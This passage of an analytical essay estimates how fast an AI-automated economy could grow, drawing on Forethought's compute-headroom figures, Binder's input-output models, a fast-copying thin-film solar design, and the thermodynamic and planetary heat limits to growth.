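The total is about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the same figures and notes that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced about one jump in ability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software would contribute about four such jumps and chip technology two.

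Production is the firmest of the three because it depends mainly on how much sunlight there is. Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow 100-fold from 0.1–0.3%, and that solar power could increase total electricity production about 3,000-fold. The first factor is already shrinking, because the 10 gigawatts in Epoch AI's chip count is roughly 0.3% of average world electricity use, the top of Forethought's range.

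The figure of 6 for chips is less certain. Present technology offers about 2, and ordinary logic that reached the Landauer limit might offer 4.5. Reaching 6 would require partly reversible circuits, and with those the limit could be higher than 6.

The figure for software is mostly guesswork. Forethought estimates that a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations. It assumes that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train and make equally good use of each operation, so matching human efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. It then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the middle of that range.

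Each of those inputs could be wrong by a lot. Nobody knows how many computer operations equal a second of brain activity, and published estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. The training figure was a projection. The largest training run in an Epoch AI summary with data to the end of 2025, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Starting from that figure, matching human efficiency would save 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the middle estimate would fall from 12 to just under 10. If 10²⁴ is roughly right, the brain shows that learning is possible with far less computation than today's models use. No working example supports the further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

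### How long the room would last

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that pace, it grows by less than one order of magnitude in two years. Forethought's 11 orders of magnitude of room for growth from chips and production on Earth would last about 28 years, or 18 years if chips improved only 200-fold. So none of these ceilings would stop AI from inventing a new technology within a year or two, unless AI made growth much faster.

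Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day, about 100 times as fast as recently. At that rate, growth through all 23 orders of magnitude would take 76 days. They regard this rate as a theoretical maximum, and point out that training a new model now takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years.

Energy supply becomes a constraint before chip efficiency does. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power that new chips draw must grow about 1.8-fold a year. If AI's total power use grew that fast, it would increase 100-fold in about eight years, to nearly a third of the electricity the world now generates. For that growth to continue, the world's whole energy supply would then have to grow almost as fast.

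## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

How fast the world's energy supply can grow depends on how soon power stations deliver the energy it takes to build more of them. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time is then ten days. If all its output went into making more panels, and everything else were free, the stock of panels would grow by a tenth of its size per day, so:

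shortest doubling time = ln 2 × payback time

That is about 6.9 days. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels immediately start helping to build others.

An economy that runs on these panels can't keep growing faster than the supply of panels can. The same limit applies to every other essential sector. Steel mills contain steel, for example, and machine tools are needed to make machine tools. The whole economy usually grows more slowly than even its slowest sector could alone, because the sectors also have to supply one another.

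### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made a rough estimate of these speeds in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect physical production to take off later than AI itself, in three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** It coaches each worker, runs factories better, and frees office workers for manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar put these gains at about twofold, threefold and twofold, which together raise output roughly tenfold.
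2. **Robots replace the workers.** Robot factories build more robots and more factories, so a shortage of labour no longer limits growth.
3. **Nanotechnology takes over.** Very small machines do the building, because small things are generally faster to make than large ones.

Robot factories using today's physical technology could double in number in about a year, by one estimate. In 2022 US manufacturers added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they owned. At that rate, they would need about two years to add value equal to those assets. Running day and night under better management could reduce this to a year or less.

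A second method estimates how quickly a single humanoid robot would pay for itself. If it cost $100,000 and did $240,000 of work a year, that would take five months. But that price assumes the makers can keep renting existing factory space. Adding the cost of new factories, and subtracting what cheap AI labour would save, brings the estimate to about a year again. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

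Growth should speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Across the whole economy, costs halve with about every three doublings of production. If the robots' doubling time fell at the same rate, it would drop from a year to a day after about 26 doublings, which would take under six years in total. But a million robots that doubled 26 times would become 67 trillion. If each used a kilowatt, about what a humanoid robot needs, together they would use more than half of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

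Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast robots could eventually double in number. A female fruit fly can lay up to 100 eggs a day, and an egg becomes an adult in a week, so in ideal conditions a population can double in about a day. Rat populations take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for robots.

This is a weak analogy. Flies multiply quickly in a jar because someone feeds them sugar and protein that other organisms made. A fair comparison would include the time needed to double the farm that grows the food. Flies also only make more flies, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that flies may be "too limited to rebuild the full physical economy".

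Algae are a better comparison, because they build themselves from sunlight, carbon dioxide and minerals. The fastest-growing species double every couple of hours. But they can't generate electricity, hold up a bridge or send energy across a continent, so they show only that some self-copying machinery can double very fast.

### A yearly doubling with present methods

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used government statistics instead. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he first asks how fast the US economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work but every industry kept its current methods.

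Input-output tables record what each of about 400 US industries buys from every other. Companion tables record how much equipment each one holds and how fast it wears out. In an economy that reinvests everything, each good satisfies this equation:

yearly output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + *g* × amount held as equipment

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to solve the equation for all the goods together, which gives *g*, the fastest steady growth rate. In a simple case, a dollar of equipment might produce a dollar of goods a year, with 30 cents used up in production and 10 cents spent on repairs. The remaining 60 cents becomes new equipment, so *g* is 0.6 per year and the economy doubles in about 14 months.

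The table gives Binder's results for factories that run day and night except during maintenance. Each row adds another source of delay or expense to the ones above it.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and AI chips | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
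| Some output going to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because it has a fixed number of workers. Extra factories would be useless without people to run them, so the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth. They write that automating research would speed up the change but might not bring it about alone.

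Robots add little to the doubling time because they pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, would do so in six weeks. Based on the tables in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. This contradicts his claim that such a rise would make no significant difference.

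The table's allowance for energy also looks too small. When he replaced all fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage, growth before accounting for construction delays fell to 0.45 per year, a doubling time of about 18 months. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and he agreed.

### The first doubling takes about four years

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no economy has today. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Metals' share would have to grow elevenfold.

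Binder therefore also modelled the change from one mix to the other, industry by industry, with the constraint that living standards not fall. Electricity is the best single measure of the economy's overall size in his model, because everything needs it and it is slow to expand. He finds that electricity production would double in about four years and again in another two. Machinery and metals start from such a low level that their output could double within months.

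Even with no construction delays and all output above present consumption reinvested, electricity would take 2.4 years to double. If people saved 30% of output and construction took longer, it could take nearly seven years. The model's growth is too fast because it assumes that full automation is complete on the first day. Starting from today's economy has the opposite effect, since industry may have changed a good deal by the time AI can do all work.

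Cotra's forecast allows AI a year or two to invent something like nanotechnology. On Binder's figures, energy production would not double in that time, so AI would have to work with roughly the power supply it started with. That would hardly matter for a laboratory-sized project, but it would if the work needed vast numbers of new machines.

### Faster growth with methods that already exist

Present production methods suit an economy with expensive labour and slow growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that changing these methods, without adding new technology, would give an automated economy a doubling time of four to eight months.

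Some of the gain comes from leaving out offices, vehicle cabs, payroll departments and everything else needed only for human workers. More comes from using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would do nearly all of its work after its output had become a negligible share of the economy's.

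Older production methods can also help an automated economy grow faster. A 1947 steel mill might have employed fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. With robots to do the work, the 1947 mill would be the better choice. The rate at which the US economy could grow if robots supplied the labour has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with expensive equipment.

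Delays become more important as growth speeds up. If new equipment takes a time *L* to come into use, the growth rate satisfies:

*g* = *g*₀ × e^(−*gL*)

Here *g*₀ is the growth rate without the delay. With a delay of one year, a *g*₀ of 0.8 per year gives actual growth of 0.49 per year. Raising *g*₀ tenfold to 8 raises actual growth only to 1.6. Further improvements to the machines therefore add less and less to growth unless robots can also build and deliver them faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

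One reader suggested making everything smaller, since many industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size. He estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for an economy of miniature machines, which would build full-sized goods later. Drexler's nanofactory relies on the same relation between size and speed. But the relation doesn't hold for ovens and electric motors, and Binder did not include it.

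### A solar power system that repays its energy in ten days

Electricity is the slowest sector in an economy without fossil fuels. With today's solar panels and otherwise known methods, it would take 1.6 years to make up for everything that went into it, compared with about a month for machine tools and under three weeks for steel. The last part of the series is therefore a search for the solar power system that could copy itself fastest, assuming decades of engineering progress but no nanotechnology.

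Today's panels last about 25 years and take about one year to repay their energy. Much of their weight is there to make them durable. If the power supply doubled every few weeks, a panel would need to last only a year, so it could be far lighter. The design has three main parts:

- **Panels** are sheets of plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll on the ground and staple down. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light so well that half a micrometre is enough.
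- **Iron-air batteries** turn iron ore into iron as they charge, then let the iron rust to release the energy. They return only about 55% of what goes in, but the ore costs almost nothing.
- **Power lines** carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres through aluminium cables at 500,000 volts above and below ground.

A square metre of film takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers about 40 watts, averaged over day and night in a sunny place. At that rate, it delivers the energy used to make it in 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days. Recovering the energy used to make the rest of the system takes much longer, as the table shows. The table's figure for panels is higher because extra panels are needed to make up for losses in the batteries and lines.

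| Part of the system | Megajoules to build, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

If that were all, the system could double in about a week. But the factories that make the parts take energy to build as well. Normally a factory spreads that energy over decades of production. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have produced little, so each panel or cable carries a larger share. For this system, with *g* as the growth rate per day:

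payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × *g*

Aluminium smelting accounts for nearly a third of the 154. The fastest possible growth rate, *g*, must equal one divided by the payback time. This holds when *g* is about 0.054 per day, which gives a payback time of 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days.

Construction delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. A new smelting cell takes up to five weeks to build, partly because its lining cracks if it heats up too fast. Moving materials between sites would add more time. Across four versions of the system, with and without batteries and long power lines, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every link in the supply chain adds 12 days.

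Anthropic's Claude helped design the system and estimated the size and construction time of the factories. Using the amount of equipment in today's factories instead gives a doubling time of 32 days, so the result depends less on Claude's estimates than readers might expect. The hardware is less certain, because nobody mass-produces these two-layer perovskite films and the proposed battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, well short of the 8,760 hours in a year.

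Even if the design worked, other industries would also have to become much faster for the economy to double every two weeks. If energy were free and the rest of the economy used known methods, doubling would still take about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would limit growth.

### The least energy a material can cost

Better technology could reduce the energy needed to make materials, but only down to a minimum set by thermodynamics. Iron releases energy when it rusts, and turning iron ore, which is chemically much like rust, into iron requires at least that much energy. If some process needed less, people could produce endless energy by repeatedly smelting iron and letting it rust.

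Chemists call this minimum the Gibbs free energy of the reaction. It is about 7 megajoules per kilogram for iron and 29 for aluminium. The best plants today use only about twice the minimum for either metal, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Getting closer usually takes more elaborate equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and building that equipment also takes energy.

Other materials have more room for improvement. Copper from sulphide ore has no such minimum, because burning off the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. But a tonne of copper requires about 200 tonnes of rock, and most of the energy goes into crushing it. Titanium makers still use far more than the minimum energy because every attempt to replace their process has failed.

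If every material in the solar design reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. An AI could shorten it further only by finding designs that need less material or different materials.

### Would nanotechnology do better?

Molecular manufacturing would not remove these limits. Machines that work at night need stored energy, and chemical bonds can hold only a limited amount per kilogram. Sending power a long way takes metal or another conductor. Binder concludes that a nanotechnological economy that stored energy and sent power over long distances would still take weeks to double its energy supply.

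An economy could avoid most of that expense by using all its energy where it collected it. The thickness of the solar panels would then limit how fast it could grow, and he can't rule out doubling times of several days. This agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate but rests on a better argument than the comparison with fruit flies.

Drexler's calculation implies that a nanofactory could copy itself within hours, but it would still need power and suitable molecules. Extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules, however good the machinery. A square metre of solar panel delivering 40 watts would take nine and a half days to supply that much energy. If the panel contained 100 grams of carbon per square metre, it could supply the energy to extract the carbon for its own replacement in about a day. Natural gas would provide carbon for far less energy while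 supplies lasted.

### Chips, ores and human choice

Binder's main reservation about the two-week figure is that vehicles, robots and computer chips might slow growth more than energy does. They have long supply chains, and their limits are hard to calculate from basic physics. In a discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could prevent even a yearly doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, so it could build more chip factories. But he said he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

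Input-output tables report averages for whole industries, so they can't show a shortage of one specialised machine that only a few companies know how to make. The critics' case is strongest for the first few doublings, when companies have had little time to train new suppliers or find substitutes.

Ores look like a less serious limit at first. He expects that over several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc will come to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. That would hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. A critic calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. No one would buy that much metal at that price, but electronics makers would need to find substitutes. Oil would run short much sooner, because building four times the present stock of equipment with today's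 methods would use up most of the oil.

People could also decide not to let the economy grow this fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It leaves regulation and physical bottlenecks as open questions, and concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. Binder expects regulation to delay growth rather than stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer than its rivals. This is plausible if countries compete freely, but less so if a few governments control the chips and agree on limits.

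Another reader asked who would want so many goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others answered that governments might use the output for an arms race, which has no natural end. But the growth rate would then depend on politics, which the tables don't cover. A commenter who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, concluded that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, and it applies to any calculation of what physics allows.

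### How many doublings the Earth has room for

The size of the planet would soon limit growth this fast. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space as heat. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*). Nearly all of that ends up as heat, but so far it warms the climate far less than greenhouse gases do.

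A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, *T*. If new heat equals a fraction *f* of the sunlight absorbed, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away:

warming = *T* × ((1 + *f*)^(1/4) − 1)

For *f* = 1%, about 60 times present energy use, the warming is about 0.6 °C if *T* is 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space. It is 0.7 °C if *T* is 288 kelvin, the average surface temperature, which Balbi and Lingam use. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would probably increase the warming. New heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight would cause 6 to 7 °C of warming. According to a study Balbi and Lingam cite, a rapid rise of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity.

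Solar power adds less heat than fusion because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight on average. If a panel reflects 10% and turns 25% into electricity, every 100 watts of sunlight yields 25 watts of electricity and adds 20 watts of heat that would otherwise have been reflected to space. That is 0.8 watts of new heat per watt of electricity. A fusion plant that was 40% efficient would add 2.5 watts. The difference depends on location, since panels add more heat on bright desert than on dark ocean.

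Some elements would run short before heat became a problem. The table uses the thin-film solar design and known reserves, and counts doublings from present energy use. The comparison is rough because much of the energy used today is fuel, which does less useful work per joule than electricity.

| Ceiling | Average electricity supply | Times present energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium reserves used up | 60 terawatts | 3 | 1.6 |
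| Tin reserves used up | 480 terawatts | 24 | 4.6 |
| Heat from fusion reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | 480 terawatts | 24 | 4.6 |
| Copper reserves used up | 1,100 terawatts | 54 | 5.8 |
| Heat from solar reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,500 terawatts | 74 | 6.2 |
| Panels cover all land | 6,000 terawatts | 290 | 8.2 |

The scarcity of some elements is the easiest limit to get around. Perovskite layers without caesium should be possible, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses. But the panels last only a year, so robots would have to recycle nearly all of the scarce elements or mine the same amount again every year.

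Land and heat are harder limits. In its work on computing, Forethought assumes that solar power could raise the world's electricity production about 3,000-fold, to roughly 10,000 terawatts. The table's figures make this doubtful, because these panels couldn't supply that much even if they covered all the land on Earth. Many of them would have to float on the oceans.

Six doublings would take about seven years at 14 months each, or just over three months at 16 days each. Collecting more sunlight in space and sending the energy to Earth would not raise the heat limit, because all of that energy would add heat to the planet. To grow past that limit, the economy would also need to put the factories and computers that used the energy in space.
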